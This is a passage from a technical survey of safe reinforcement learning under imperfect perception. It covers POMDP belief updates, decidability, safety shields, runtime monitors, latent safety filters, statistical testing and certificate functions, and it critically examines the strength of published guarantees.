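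The method avoids misread labels because it defines "unsafe" by the true state, so perception errors affect only what the controller does. But it requires the true dynamics, which a learned latent model is supposed to replace. The guarantee also assumes that new runs have the same controller and the same distribution of starting states as the recorded ones. After a policy update, the designer has to collect new runs, as with the transition loss.

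### Errors that somebody chooses

An attacker can cause errors exactly when they matter, so an average error rate gives no protection. A single false "package collected" is enough to make the delivery robot fail. *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) identifies the labelling function as the natural target for this reason, and because it may run as a separate program from the policy, which gives an attacker another way in. Attacks also undermine conformal prediction, since manipulated images don't come from the same distribution as the calibration images.

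One defence is to train against attacks of limited size. *TCRL* (2026) considers attackers that can shift each observation within a small fixed limit and choose the shift that does the most damage, for example by maximising the expected safety cost. Some also coordinate their shifts across steps, unlike attacks that treat each step separately.

*SpecGuard* (2024) measures how sensor attacks on robotic vehicles affect compliance with specifications written in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL for numerical signals. It trains a recovery policy under attack and uses the vehicle's past states to estimate its true current state. In a comparison with five earlier recovery methods, vehicles with *SpecGuard* violated their mission specifications a fifth as often and recovered successfully twice as often. These results apply to the attacks in the experiments. A new attacker need not choose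 attacks at random from that set, so the measured violation rate is not an upper bound on the rate that attacker could cause.

### When the state itself is hidden

Perfect label recognition does not help with facts that the sensors cannot detect, such as whether a worker is standing behind a shelf. An encoder can also create hidden state by discarding information. In the ten-cell corridor, all the cells share one latent state, and the probability of leaving that state depends on how long the robot has been in it, so the sequence of latent states is not an MDP. A robot that counted its steps could predict exactly when it would leave.

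In the corridor, the robot can see its real state, so the theorem of Delgrange and colleagues still applies, and the designer can train a better encoder. The theorem does not apply if the sensors do not show the real state, because the encoder then has no real state to map.

The standard solution in a POMDP is for the agent to maintain a belief, a probability distribution b over the possible states. After an action a and a new observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

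b′(s′) is proportional to O(o | s′) · Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s),

where O(o | s′) is the probability of observing o in state s′ and the sum runs over all previous states s. Suppose the robot believes that a worker is behind the shelf with probability 0.1. Its detector notices a worker there 90% of the time and gives a false alarm 5% of the time. After an alarm the belief rises to 0.67, and after silence it falls to 0.012. The belief contains everything in the history that is relevant for choosing actions, so the agent can treat it as the state of a new MDP. But that MDP has infinitely many states.

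### Questions that no algorithm can settle

For a finite MDP, a model checker can compute the highest achievable satisfaction probability for any LTL formula. For a finite POMDP, this is impossible in general, even if every probability is known exactly. According to *Revealing POMDPs* (2025), quantitative analysis is undecidable even for F goal, meaning that no algorithm can determine, for every POMDP, whether some policy reaches the goal with a probability above a threshold such as 0.99. Nor can any algorithm determine, for every POMDP, whether the agent can get arbitrarily close to probability 1. Both results extend to reach-avoid specifications, since F goal is the special case without crash states.

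Some questions about whether a probability is exactly 1 or above 0 remain decidable. The following table combines results from *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (2009) for four kinds of formula. G F b means b happens infinitely often, and F G up means up eventually holds forever.

| Can some policy satisfy the formula… | F goal | G ¬crash | G F b | F G up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
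| with probability 1? | exponential time | exponential time | exponential time | undecidable |
| with positive probability? | polynomial time | exponential time | undecidable | exponential time |

To decide whether the agent can reach the goal with probability 1, an algorithm only has to track which states are possible, not how likely each is. A POMDP with n states has at most 2ⁿ sets of possible states, which explains the exponential time. For a threshold of 0.99, the exact beliefs matter, and there are infinitely many of them.

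These results concern only the search for a policy over an infinite horizon, among policies with unlimited memory. *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (2013) shows that if the policy may have only finite memory, the questions about probability 1 and positive probability become decidable for every LTL formula, while the threshold question remains undecidable. Verifying a given finite-memory policy is easy in principle, because the POMDP's states combined with the policy's memory states form a finite Markov chain, for which a model checker can compute the satisfaction probability exactly. A designer who fixes the number of memory states in advance could check every deterministic policy of that size, since there are finitely many. With a fixed time limit, there are also only finitely many histories, so the threshold question is decidable.

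In a revealing POMDP, every transition has some chance of showing the agent its exact current state. *Revealing POMDPs* proves that exponential time is enough to answer both the qualitative and quantitative questions in this setting for parity conditions, and so for all LTL formulas.

### A learned belief with an error bound

In a large environment, even updating the belief takes too much computation, and the probabilities that Bayes' rule requires are unknown. Most deep reinforcement learning algorithms instead compress the history with a recurrent network, but nothing guarantees that the network retains the information the agent needs. In *The Wasserstein Believer*, Avalos, Delgrange and colleagues (2023) learn both a latent POMDP and a fast approximation of its belief update, and prove a bound on the resulting error.

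The method assumes that during training, the algorithm can observe the true state of the environment as well as the agent's observation. The earlier latent models did not need this as a separate assumption because the agent always saw the state. Once trained, the agent needs only the observations. The assumption is realistic in a simulator, where the program's memory contains the state, or in a laboratory with additional sensors, but not for a robot that has to learn in a building where nobody can measure what is behind the shelves. The method also assumes that every episode eventually ends with a reset that the agent can observe.

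Training alternates between three components:

1. The Wasserstein auto-encoder from their earlier work learns a latent model from pairs of a true state and an observation. Its decoder also predicts which observation belongs to each latent state.
2. A belief network takes the previous latent belief, the action and the new observation, and outputs the next belief. Training brings this output closer to the result of Bayes' rule in the latent model.
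3. The policy chooses actions from the numbers that describe the current belief. It cannot change the belief network, so the belief continues to represent the hidden state rather than whatever happens to be useful for the current policy.

The main theorem compares the policy's return in the environment with its return in the latent POMDP, on average over the histories that the agent encounters. If rewards are at most 1 in size, the gap is at most the following share of the highest possible return, 1/(1 − γ):

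L_R + A_R + L_B + γ/(1 − γ) · (L + A + L_B + L_O).

L_R and L are the reward and transition losses, as before. L_O measures errors in the predicted observations, and L_B measures how far the belief network is from the exact belief. A_R and A measure how much the true latent state differs from one drawn at random from the agent's belief, in reward and in next state respectively. At γ = 0.99, the factor in front of the bracket is again 99. Even if the reward terms are zero and the other four losses are 0.001 each, the bound is about 0.4, or 40% of the highest return.

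The term A also has a floor that training cannot remove. Suppose the robot's belief correctly gives equal probability to two latent states, one with a worker behind the shelf and one without, and these lead to different next latent states. A state drawn from the belief is wrong half the time, so A is 0.5 at this step even if the model is also correct. If this happens at one step in 100, A averages 0.005 and contributes 0.495 to the bound. Avalos and colleagues describe the guarantee for the case where all losses go to zero, but A cannot go to zero in an environment with relevant hidden state.

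L_B is also hard to measure. It compares beliefs after the whole history, whereas the belief network trains on one update at a time, starting from its own previous output, so small errors can accumulate. The training loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is easier to optimise than the Wasserstein distance used in the theorem. For a finite latent space, Pinsker's inequality gives a bound on the distance in terms of the divergence, but guaranteeing an error of at most 0.001 in a single update requires a divergence of at most two millionths.

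A second theorem shows that two histories with similar beliefs have similar values, so the belief is a suitable input for the policy. Its error term divides the losses by the probability of each history. In one experiment, the agent sees a card at every step and has to name the suit of the card from eight steps earlier. There are about 65,000 possible sequences of eight suits, so for a typical history this division multiplies the losses by at least that much.

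The experimental results are more encouraging than the bounds. In the card task, the method was the only one of three that learned to remember cards for that long. In a version of Space Invaders that hides which way the aliens move, it scored higher than both a standard recurrent agent and an earlier algorithm that also learns beliefs. In a pole-balancing task that hides velocities, the recurrent agent learned faster, but the new method eventually caught up.

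Avalos and colleagues leave formally verified policies for POMDPs to future work. Their theorems are about returns, so someone would first have to prove a version for the probability of satisfying a formula. Another obstacle is that the policy's memory is a vector of real numbers, which can take infinitely many values, so a model checker cannot build the finite Markov chain that makes finite-memory policies easy to verify.

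## Can a shield enforce the specification while the agent learns and acts?

A shield checks individual actions, whereas the guarantees so far apply to a policy that has been fixed and measured. It sits between the agent and the environment, and blocks or replaces any action that could lead to a violation according to a model. The shield depends on that model, but not on how the policy chose the action, whether the policy's memory is finite, or whether training has changed the policy since the last check.

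### A game against the environment

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) explain the construction with a hot-water tank. An agent opens and closes the inflow valve and learns to save energy. The 100-litre tank must never overflow or run dry, and after each change the valve must keep its setting for at least three seconds. How energy use depends on the water level is unknown, but the designer knows that the outflow is between 0 and 1 litre per second, and that the inflow is between 1 and 2 litres per second when the valve is open. The model consists only of these limits and contains no probabilities.

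1. Translate the specification into an automaton with an error state. This works for safety formulas such as G ¬crash.
2. Write a second automaton, called the abstraction, that describes which observations can follow which actions.
3. Combine the two into a game. In each round the environment picks any observation that the abstraction permits, and the agent picks an action. The agent loses if the specification's automaton reaches its error state.
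4. Compute the winning region. Start with all states except the errors, remove every state in which the agent may be left without an action that is sure to stay inside the set, and repeat until the set stops shrinking.
5. While the agent runs, allow exactly those actions that stay in the winning region whatever the environment does.

For the tank, the game has 602 states, and the computation takes less than a second. The resulting shield blocks the valve from opening above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. When the level is low, it keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres before a closed valve may open again.

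If the environment behaves as the abstraction allows, the shielded agent never violates the specification, during training or afterwards. This guarantee holds for any length of time and doesn't depend on a discount factor or transition loss. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if some environment that fits the abstraction could then force a violation. In their grid-world and driving experiments, shielded agents had no violations and mostly learned faster than unshielded ones. The shield has to stay on after training, since an agent whose unsafe actions are always replaced may never learn to avoid them.

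The abstraction may include transitions that never happen, which only makes the shield more cautious, but omitting a possible transition is dangerous. For example, if a leak raises the outflow to 2 litres per second, closing the valve at 4 litres empties the tank before the valve may open again. In the game, any observation that the abstraction excludes counts as a permanent win for the agent. Without this rule, the environment could always win by breaking the abstraction, and no shield would exist. But the rule also makes the shield allow every action after such an observation.

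The patrol robot crashes with probability 0.001 per step, but its latent model has no transition to a crash, so a shield computed from that model blocks nothing. If the designer adds the missing transition and a crash is possible whatever the robot does, the winning region is empty and no shield exists.

### Capping the risk

A probabilistic shield tolerates some risk, but it needs the transition probabilities as well as knowledge of which transitions are possible. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) tested a version called a δ-shield on PAC-MAN and on a warehouse. A model checker computes the lowest achievable probability of a violation from each state and after each action. The shield blocks an action if its risk exceeds the state's minimum by more than a set factor.

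A δ-shield limits the risk of each decision but not the total risk. If a shield lets the agent add a 1% risk of crashing at every step, an agent that always does so has a 63% chance of crashing within 100 steps. The shield's limit is a multiple of the minimum risk in each state, so where that minimum is zero, the shield allows no risk.

In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) use an example like the following to prove that no shield can always enforce a cap between 0 and 1 on the total risk and also leave every safe policy alone. Suppose chance sends a robot into a left or a right corridor with equal probability. Each corridor has a safe route and a shortcut on which the robot crashes with probability 0.02, and the cap on the total risk is 0.01. A policy that takes only one of the shortcuts meets the cap, but a policy that takes both has a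 risk of 0.02. When the robot picks the left shortcut, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done on the right. Allowing both shortcuts therefore lets some policies exceed the cap, while blocking either one interferes with a safe policy.

A shield can still, for example, allow the left shortcut and block the right one. Heck and colleagues build such shields by first allowing only the safest actions. They then go through a log of the agent's decisions and permit each one if the riskiest policy that the shield would then allow still meets the cap. The shield may change only between episodes. If it granted permissions during an episode, it would permit the shortcut in whichever corridor the robot had entered, and the total risk would again be 0.02.

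The table shows some of their results for agents trained without regard to safety. The δ-shield here is a variant that limits the added risk instead of the factor. "Allowed" is the share of the agent's actions that the shield let through.

| Task | Risk without shield | Cap | Classical shield: allowed | δ-shield: risk | δ-shield: allowed | Shield built from log: risk | Shield built from log: allowed |
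|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor | 0.125 | 0.10 | 2% | 0 | 2% | 0.100 | 20% |
| Slippery corridor | 0.125 | 0.20 | 2% | 0.125 | 74% | 0.125 | 97% |
| Power management | 0.479 | 0.05 | 77% | 0.479 | 100% | 0.050 | 85% |
| Drone delivery | 0.240 | 0.20 | 21% | 0.240 | 100% | 0.200 | 66% |

In the power-management task, the δ-shield blocked nothing, and the risk was almost ten times the cap. The classical shield eliminated all risk, but in the corridor it overruled 98% of the agent's decisions, even though the unshielded agent's risk was already below the second cap. The shield built from the log kept risk within every cap and was less restrictive than the classical shield.

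Heck and colleagues assume that the probabilities are known exactly. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* drops this assumption and computes the shield for the worst case within a set of models learned from samples. Its shield tracks a violation budget. Before each step, the agent assigns each possible next state the amount of risk it will accept from there, and the worst-case average of these amounts must not exceed its current budget. In the corridor example, the robot starts with a budget of 0.01 and can assign 0.02 to the left corridor and 0 to the right, or the reverse.

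With this device, the shield admits exactly the policies that are safe in all the models. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem, which concerns shields that observe only the agent's decisions on the path it takes. If the set of models contains the real environment, the cap holds there during and after training. The experiments also confirm that shields computed from point estimates of probabilities can violate the specification. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recomputes the shield as new data improve an interval model of the environment.

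Both methods inherit the limits of interval models. For G ¬crash, the designer usually has to add a time limit or say which transitions are impossible, since otherwise no policy meets the cap.

### Checking the model at run time

Justified speculative control accepts that the model may be wrong and tests it at every step. Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, start with a model in which differential equations describe the physics and a controller may choose among several actions. They use a theorem prover to show that no sequence of permitted choices leads to an unsafe state. From the same model, software derives two formulas that are quick to evaluate:

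- The controller monitor tests whether the proof covers a proposed action.
- The model monitor takes the previous state, the action and the new state, and tests whether the equations allow that transition.

As long as the last transition passes the model monitor, the agent may choose only actions that pass the controller monitor. If the transition fails, the agent may choose any action, because the restrictions came from a model that has just turned out to be wrong, and they might forbid the action that would save the car. Fulton and Platzer prove that if the environment always behaves as the model permits, every state the agent reaches is safe under any learning algorithm.

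This theorem guarantees nothing after a mismatch. The monitor checks each transition only after it happens, so if the first unmodelled event is a crash, the warning comes too late. If the car survives, later transitions may fit the equations again and the restrictions return, but the guarantee does not automatically resume. The proof requires a starting state with enough braking distance, which the car may no longer have, so somebody would first have to check that the new state meets this condition.

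Fulton and Platzer tested the method on a car that has to follow another without hitting or losing it. They trained agents for 100,000 steps and ran the resulting policies from 12,848 starting states. In the last two rows, a fault that the model does not include moved the cars 2 units closer together in 5% of steps.

| Training | Crashed | Fell behind | Followed steadily |
|---|---|---|---|
| With monitors | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
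| Without monitors | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| With monitors, faults | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| Without monitors, faults | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The monitors prevented nearly all crashes even with faults, although no theorem covers that case. A variant that rewards the agent for returning to modelled behaviour reduced crashes further when faults were frequent, from 41 to 34 at a fault rate of 50%. But the car fell behind its leader from 96% of the starting states. Fulton and Platzer write that their method fell behind less often than ordinary learning, though their figures show it did so more than five times as often.

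Applying this idea to a latent model is not straightforward, because a model monitor needs a model that rules out some transitions, and a neural network with a softmax output gives every transition a nonzero probability. The designer would have to choose a probability below which a transition counts as a mismatch, and rare but normal transitions would then also trigger the alarm.

### Simulating futures in a latent model

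Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do without a hand-written model. Their agent learns a latent model from images while it trains, using a standard architecture called DreamerV3 with an added output that predicts violations. The environment has to supply the true safety labels during training. The agent also learns two policies: a task policy that maximises reward and a backup policy that only tries to avoid violations. Before each action, the shield does the following:

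1. It encodes the current image and the history as a latent state.
2. From there, it simulates m futures in the latent model, starting with the proposed action and continuing with the task policy.
3. It computes the share of these futures that contain no violation within n steps.
4. If this share is at least 1 − Δ + ε, the agent carries out the proposed action. Otherwise the backup policy chooses. Δ is the tolerated risk and ε is a margin for errors.

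The guarantee combines a bound on the model's error with Hoeffding's inequality. Suppose that in every state the latent model's prediction is within total variation distance ε/(2n) of the truth. Over n steps, this changes the probability of a violation by at most ε/2. If

m ≥ (2/ε²) · ln(2/δ),

then sampling adds at most another ε/2, with probability at least 1 − δ. An action that passes the test therefore leads to a violation within n steps with probability at most Δ, if the agent goes on following the task policy.

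The 2023 theorem requires only a distance of at most ε/n, which is too weak. Its proof halves the accumulated error by comparing average state frequencies, but whether a run contains a violation does not depend on average frequencies. For the patrol robot over 100 steps, the proof's formula bounds the difference between model and reality at 0.05, but the actual difference is 0.095. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) instead requires a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most ε²/(2n²) in every state. By Pinsker's inequality, this implies the required distance of at most ε/(2n).

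Their experiments on Atari games used Δ = 0.1, ε = 0.09, n = 30 and m = 512. These values require the latent model's error to be at most 0.0015 in every state, but the latent models that Delgrange and colleagues measured had average errors of 0.13 or more. If the agent learned the probabilities by counting, the theorem for finite environments would require about 46 million tries of each action in each state (for δ = 0.05, four actions and four possible next states). Even for a model within the error limit, the theorem gives only 75% confidence in each 512-simulation test, because it reserves half of ε for the model's error. The simulations also run for only 15 of the 30 steps. The experiments use a learned estimate of future violations for the rest, which the theorem does not cover.

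As with a δ-shield, the tolerated risk is local, so a 10% risk in every 30 steps compounds to 65% over 300 steps. Once the backup policy takes over, safety depends on how well that policy has learned, so the guarantee is weakest early in training. *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* (2022) derives its shield from a learned model in a different way, but its safety theorem also assumes that the model is close to the environment with high probability.

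The approach works much better as a training method than you would expect from these numbers. Over 10 million steps of the game Kung Fu Master, the shield cut violations from 427,476 to 10,936, and the best score rose. Violations also fell in the other four games, though in Enduro two ordinary agents without a latent model or a shield had even fewer. Each result comes from a single training run. The 2024 experiments used simulated robots that see only camera images, and their results are averages over five runs. The table compares the shield with an agent that uses the same latent model but only receives penalties for violations.

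| Task | Violations, shield | Violations, penalties only | Return, shield | Return, penalties only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1, 1 million frames | 9,354 | 24,996 | 17.3 | 19.2 |
| PointGoal2, 1.5 million frames | 29,720 | 52,157 | 10.6 | 15.8 |
| CarGoal1, 1 million frames | 11,423 | 28,639 | 8.9 | 11.2 |

The shielded agents still had about one violation per 50 to 110 frames during training. That rate is a large improvement, but it is too high for a physical robot learning near people.

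### Safe sets from camera images

Robotics researchers use latent models in a way that is closer to the original game. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) deals with failures that are hard to express in equations, such as a robot arm spilling the contents of a bag. People label camera images as failures or not, and a classifier ℓ learns to assign 1 to safe latent states and −1 to failures. The safe set then follows from the equation

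V(z) = min( ℓ(z), max over a of V(f(z, a)) ),

where f(z, a) is the latent state that the model predicts after action a. V(z) is −1 if a failure has occurred or if every sequence of actions leads to one, which makes the states with V = 1 the counterpart of the winning region. The latent space is too large to compute V exactly, so a neural network approximates it, and another network learns the actions that lead away from failure. The resulting latent safety filter overrides the robot's policy when V gets too low. It can fail because of an error in the classifier, the latent model or V itself, and nobody has proved a bound on any of them. (A certificate function also assigns a value to each state, but somebody has to check its properties.)

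*AnySafe* (2025) lets the user specify the failure while the robot is running, by providing an image of what to avoid. The filter then treats all latent states similar enough to this image as failures. The calibrated similarity threshold is one more thing that can be wrong.

Errors in the latent model are worst where it has no data. In one example from *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), the training data never show the robot entering the failure region. When the latent model simulates the robot entering that region, it predicts that the robot then "teleports" to a safe place. V is therefore high where it should be low. The paper makes the filter account for the model's uncertainty, so that it also steers away from situations that the data do not cover.

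*When World Models Lie* (2026) instead uses errors observed while the robot runs. After each step, the filter compares the predicted latent state with the one it infers from the new image. It uses these errors to compute a region around its next prediction, then takes the lowest value of V inside that region. A run of bad predictions therefore makes the filter gradually more cautious, unlike the model monitor of Fulton and Platzer, which does not respond by degrees. Adaptive conformal inference sets the region's size, enlarging it after each miss, when the inferred state falls outside the region, and shrinking it otherwise, so that the long-run share of misses approaches a chosen level. This limits how often misses occur, but they could still coincide with the dangerous moments.

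No adjustment of this kind helps if the danger is invisible. Both *AnySafe* and the work on uncertainty train with labels for failures that can be seen in the image. Suppose a robot has to lift pans, of which 10% are dangerously hot, and hot and cold pans look the same. They share a latent state, so the filter treats them alike. If it lets the robot lift the pans, it accepts every failure. If the designer calibrates it to accept at most 1% of the failures, it also refuses 99% of the cold pans. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) measures this cost, the safe actions that a filter must refuse because its latent state lacks the relevant information. It compares three designs:

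- a safety classifier on top of a finished latent model;
- a latent model trained to predict the safety labels as well;
- a separate encoder trained only on those labels.

The second and third can recover details that the sensors recorded but an ordinary latent model would discard. None of them can recover a temperature that no sensor measured.

### When the shield misperceives the state

A shield for the water tank has to read the water level correctly. If a neural network estimates the state from images, the shield may allow actions that are safe in the estimated state but not in the true one. One response is to replace the strict division between safe and unsafe actions with probabilities. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) treats noisy sensor readings as probabilities, scales the policy's probability for each action by the probability that the action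 is safe, and renormalizes. Suppose the policy chooses equally between two actions that are safe with probabilities 0.99 and 0.5. The shield changes their shares to 66% and 34%, which lowers the risk from 25.5% to 17.4%. Because the adjustment is smooth, the usual convergence guarantees for learning still apply, but the shield does not cap the risk.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) keeps the sharp line but replaces the estimated state with a conformal prediction set, which contains the true state with a chosen probability. The shield allows only actions that are safe in every state in the set, which can leave the agent with no allowed action. For example, if the set for a taxiing aircraft contains one position too far left and another too far right, steering left is unsafe from the first and steering right is unsafe from the second. The paper bounds the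 probability of reaching an unsafe state for its basic shield, provided no such stuck states exist, and leaves guarantees for the conformal version to future work. As with conformal sets of labels, the coverage holds for one image at a time, so misses can add up over a run.

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) models perception as a POMDP in which the probability of each misreading is known only to lie within an interval. It compares its shields with the conformal shield on a taxiing task, where a network estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line. One set of tests uses error rates chosen to do as much harm as possible. Each configuration gets 200 simulated runs of 20 steps, so even a shield that never failed could have a true failure probability as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence.

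### Safe but stuck

A shield that blocks too many actions can make a task impossible even though G ¬crash still holds. Goodall and Belardinelli describe a robot whose task policy steers towards a hazardous area because the shortest way to the goal crosses it. The shield brakes, the task policy steers back towards the hazard, and the cycle repeats. A more accurate shield would not end this cycle. They instead penalise the task policy for predicted violations, so that it learns to propose a detour. Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield takes the first safe one.

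Neither method can force the robot to reach the goal, because a shield enforces only safety formulas and F goal is not one. For ¬crash U goal, a shield can block actions that lead to a crash or a dead end, but it can't stop the robot from driving in circles forever. The designer can add a deadline, such as reaching the goal within 200 steps. The shield can then count down the remaining steps and block any action that makes arriving in time too unlikely. This calculation relies on the model's probabilities over the whole horizon. If the model is off by 0.001 per step, the real probability of arriving in time without a crash can be up to 0.18 lower than the one the shield computes.

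## What can be certified without a learned latent model?

When the specification has a deadline and every episode ends in a clear success or failure, the designer can also get a guarantee without a model by running the finished policy many times and counting the failures.

Suppose the policy fails with probability p in each episode. N independent episodes then all succeed with probability (1 − p)^N. If p were above ε, a clean record would have a probability below (1 − ε)^N, which is at most δ if

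N ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε).

For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, this gives 2,995 episodes. If none of them fails, the designer has 95% confidence that the policy fails in at most 0.1% of episodes. An agent that knows p_min rules out unseen transitions in the same way, but here each sample is a whole episode. If one episode fails, the Clopper–Pearson method gives the same bound after about 4,740 episodes, provided the designer fixed that number in advance.

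This calculation does not use states. The encoder may merge states it should keep apart, the policy may have recurrent memory, and the environment may contain facts that no sensor detects, but the count includes any failures that result. The designer does need a correct verdict on each test episode, so someone must know the true labels during testing, even if the robot has no access to them.

The designer also has to choose the policy before the test. Suppose they test 20 policies that each fail slightly more than 0.1% of the time. Each has an almost 5% chance of producing 2,995 clean episodes, so the chance that at least one passes is about 64%.

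### Where counting stops working

To show that at most one episode in a million fails, the designer needs about three million episodes without a failure. A robot in constant use may well need a failure rate this low, because even a small risk per delivery adds up over thousands of deliveries.

Counting also fails if no finite episode can show whether the specification holds. As Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023) point out in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, statistical methods usually need finite runs that reveal this. Suppose the patrol robot has a one-in-a-million chance of crashing at each step. It has a 74% chance of completing 2,995 episodes of 100 steps without a crash, but its probability of satisfying G ¬crash is 0.

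The third problem is that the environment can change after the test. If the distribution over episodes in deployment is within total variation distance d of the test distribution, the failure probability can rise by up to d. Small changes add up over an episode, just as model errors do. If each transition distribution shifts by 0.001 in total variation, the bound on the failure probability for 100-step episodes rises from 0.1% to 9.6%.

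### Testing before and after learning

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees Satisfying Temporal Logic Specifications*, Krasowski, Akella and colleagues (2022) build a training procedure around such tests. They write the specification in signal temporal logic and give each run a robustness score that is at least 0 exactly when the run satisfies the specification. After N test runs, they can say with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^N that a new run will score at least as high as the worst of them with probability at least 1 − ε. If that worst score is at least 0, no test run failed, and the formula is the one above.

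1. Start with a controller that is believed to be safe. Add a random disturbance from a small set to each of its actions and test the result. If it passes, enlarge the set and test again. Keep the largest set that passed before the first failure.
2. Train a reinforcement learning agent that may change the controller's actions only by amounts in this set. Its reward concerns performance alone.
3. Test the trained agent.

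The repeated tests in step 1 do not weaken the confidence, because their order is fixed and testing stops at the first failure. An unsafe set can be accepted only if the first unsafe set in the sequence passes its test.

Step 3 is necessary because random disturbances mostly cancel out, while an agent can push in the same direction at every step. In the experiment, the agent learned to choose actions mostly near the edge of the permitted set. The guarantee for the trained agent therefore comes entirely from step 3. Step 1 makes the agent more likely to pass, but no theorem covers its behaviour during training.

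The task was to drive a small robot to a goal and, if a moving obstacle came too close, to evade it by turning in a prescribed direction. Passing the test of 50 runs gives 92.3% confidence that the specification is satisfied at least 95% of the time. Both the controller and the trained agent passed. The agent's average robustness, a score that also rewards reaching the goal quickly, was 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the controller. The gain was small partly because the agent could change the speed by at most 0.002 metres per second and the turning rate by at most 0.01 radians per second. Krasowski and colleagues assume that a safe controller is available at the start and that the system's behaviour does not change over time.

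### Tolerating a bounded shift

Conformal prediction can give guarantees for whole trajectories, including warnings during a run. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) predicts the rest of the trajectory and uses it to estimate the final robustness. The method measures how far the predicted robustness exceeds the true robustness on calibration runs, and takes a high quantile C of these errors. In a new run, the true robustness is at least the predicted value minus C, with the chosen probability.

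To allow for a change in the environment, the method uses a larger C, so that the guarantee also holds for every distribution within a given f-divergence (a family of measures of difference that includes total variation distance) of the one that produced the calibration runs. The paper tests this 50 times with 2,000 calibration trajectories and 100 trajectories from a shifted distribution. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) applies the idea to a learned controller, with a safety override that takes over if the lowest robustness consistent with the enlarged prediction sets is negative.

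For total variation distance, the correction is easy to calculate. A designer who wants 99% coverage and expects a shift of at most 0.005 calibrates for 99.5%. If the shift could be 0.02, no finite C is large enough, because 2% of the new runs could be arbitrarily bad. Somebody has to supply the limit on the shift, since data from before a change contain no information about its size. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, instead use a small dataset from deployment to estimate how much more or less likely each trajectory is there than in training, and weight the calibration data accordingly. Errors in these estimates cause errors in the coverage.

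A conformal guarantee of 99.9% is also weaker than a zero-failure test with the same percentage. After 999 calibration runs, a new run scores worse than all of them with probability at most 0.1%. This requires a third of the 2,995 episodes needed for the zero-failure test because the 0.1% is an average over all the calibration sets the designer might have drawn, including unlucky ones that contain no bad runs.

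### A function that proves success

For ¬crash U goal without a deadline, a certificate function can replace the count. It assigns a number to each state, and a few conditions on single steps imply a bound for the whole infinite run. Žikelić and colleagues use a type called a reach-avoid supermartingale, from their earlier work. For a fixed policy, it is a continuous function V with four properties:

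- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 in every initial state.
- V is at least λ in every unsafe state, for some λ above 1.
- In every state outside the target where V is at most λ, the average of V over the next states is at most V − ε, for some fixed ε above 0.

If such a function exists, the policy reaches the target without first entering an unsafe state with probability at least 1 − 1/λ. V never rises on average, so if it starts at 1 or below, it reaches λ with probability at most 1/λ. A higher probability would push the expected value of V above 1. (This is Ville's inequality for supermartingales, random processes whose expected next value is never above the current one.) The run also cannot stay between the target and the level λ forever. Each step there lowers the expected value of V by at least ε, and V cannot fall below 0, so the run reaches either the target or λ after at most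 1/ε steps on average.

The delivery robot has a simple certificate. Let V be 0 at the goal, 1 in the working state and λ after a crash. From the working state, the average next value is

0.01 · 0 + 0.989 · 1 + 0.001 · λ,

which is below 1 if λ is below 11. The certified probability can therefore come as close as we like to 1 − 1/11 ≈ 0.909, the robot's true probability of success. The proof uses no discount factor or deadline.

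If we check the same function against the latent model that rules out crashes, the last term disappears and every λ passes, so we could "prove" a success probability of 0.999999. A certificate depends on the transition probabilities used to check it, even though it does not depend on the agent's latent states.

For G ¬crash, there is no target to reach, and V only has to be non-increasing on average. In the patrol task this requires 0.999 + 0.001λ ≤ 1, so λ is at most 1 and this V gives no guarantee. No other function could give one, because the robot is certain to crash eventually.

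### Training the function and checking it

In a continuous environment, a suitable V is hard to guess, so researchers train a neural network to serve as V. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops et al., 2024) describes the usual loop between a learner and a verifier.

1. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm produces a policy.
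2. The learner trains V on sampled states, with a loss that is positive wherever V violates one of the conditions. It also adjusts the policy.
3. The verifier covers the state space with a grid and checks the conditions at each grid point, with a safety margin.
4. If a check fails only because of the margin, the verifier refines the grid there. If the point itself violates a condition, the verifier returns it to the learner as a counterexample, and training continues.

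The loop ends when every check passes. V is then a valid certificate, no matter how unreliable the training was, because the proof depends only on the verifier.

The margin accounts for the states between grid points. Let L_π, L_f and L_V be Lipschitz constants of the policy, the dynamics and V. If the state moves by a distance r, the policy's action changes by at most L_π · r, the next state by at most L_f(1 + L_π) · r, and the value of V there by at most

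K · r, where K = L_V · L_f · (1 + L_π).

If every state in a cell is within τ of the cell's grid point, the average value of V one step after that point must be more than Kτ below the lowest value of V in the cell. The verifier bounds that average by also dividing the possible disturbances into cells and using their known probabilities.

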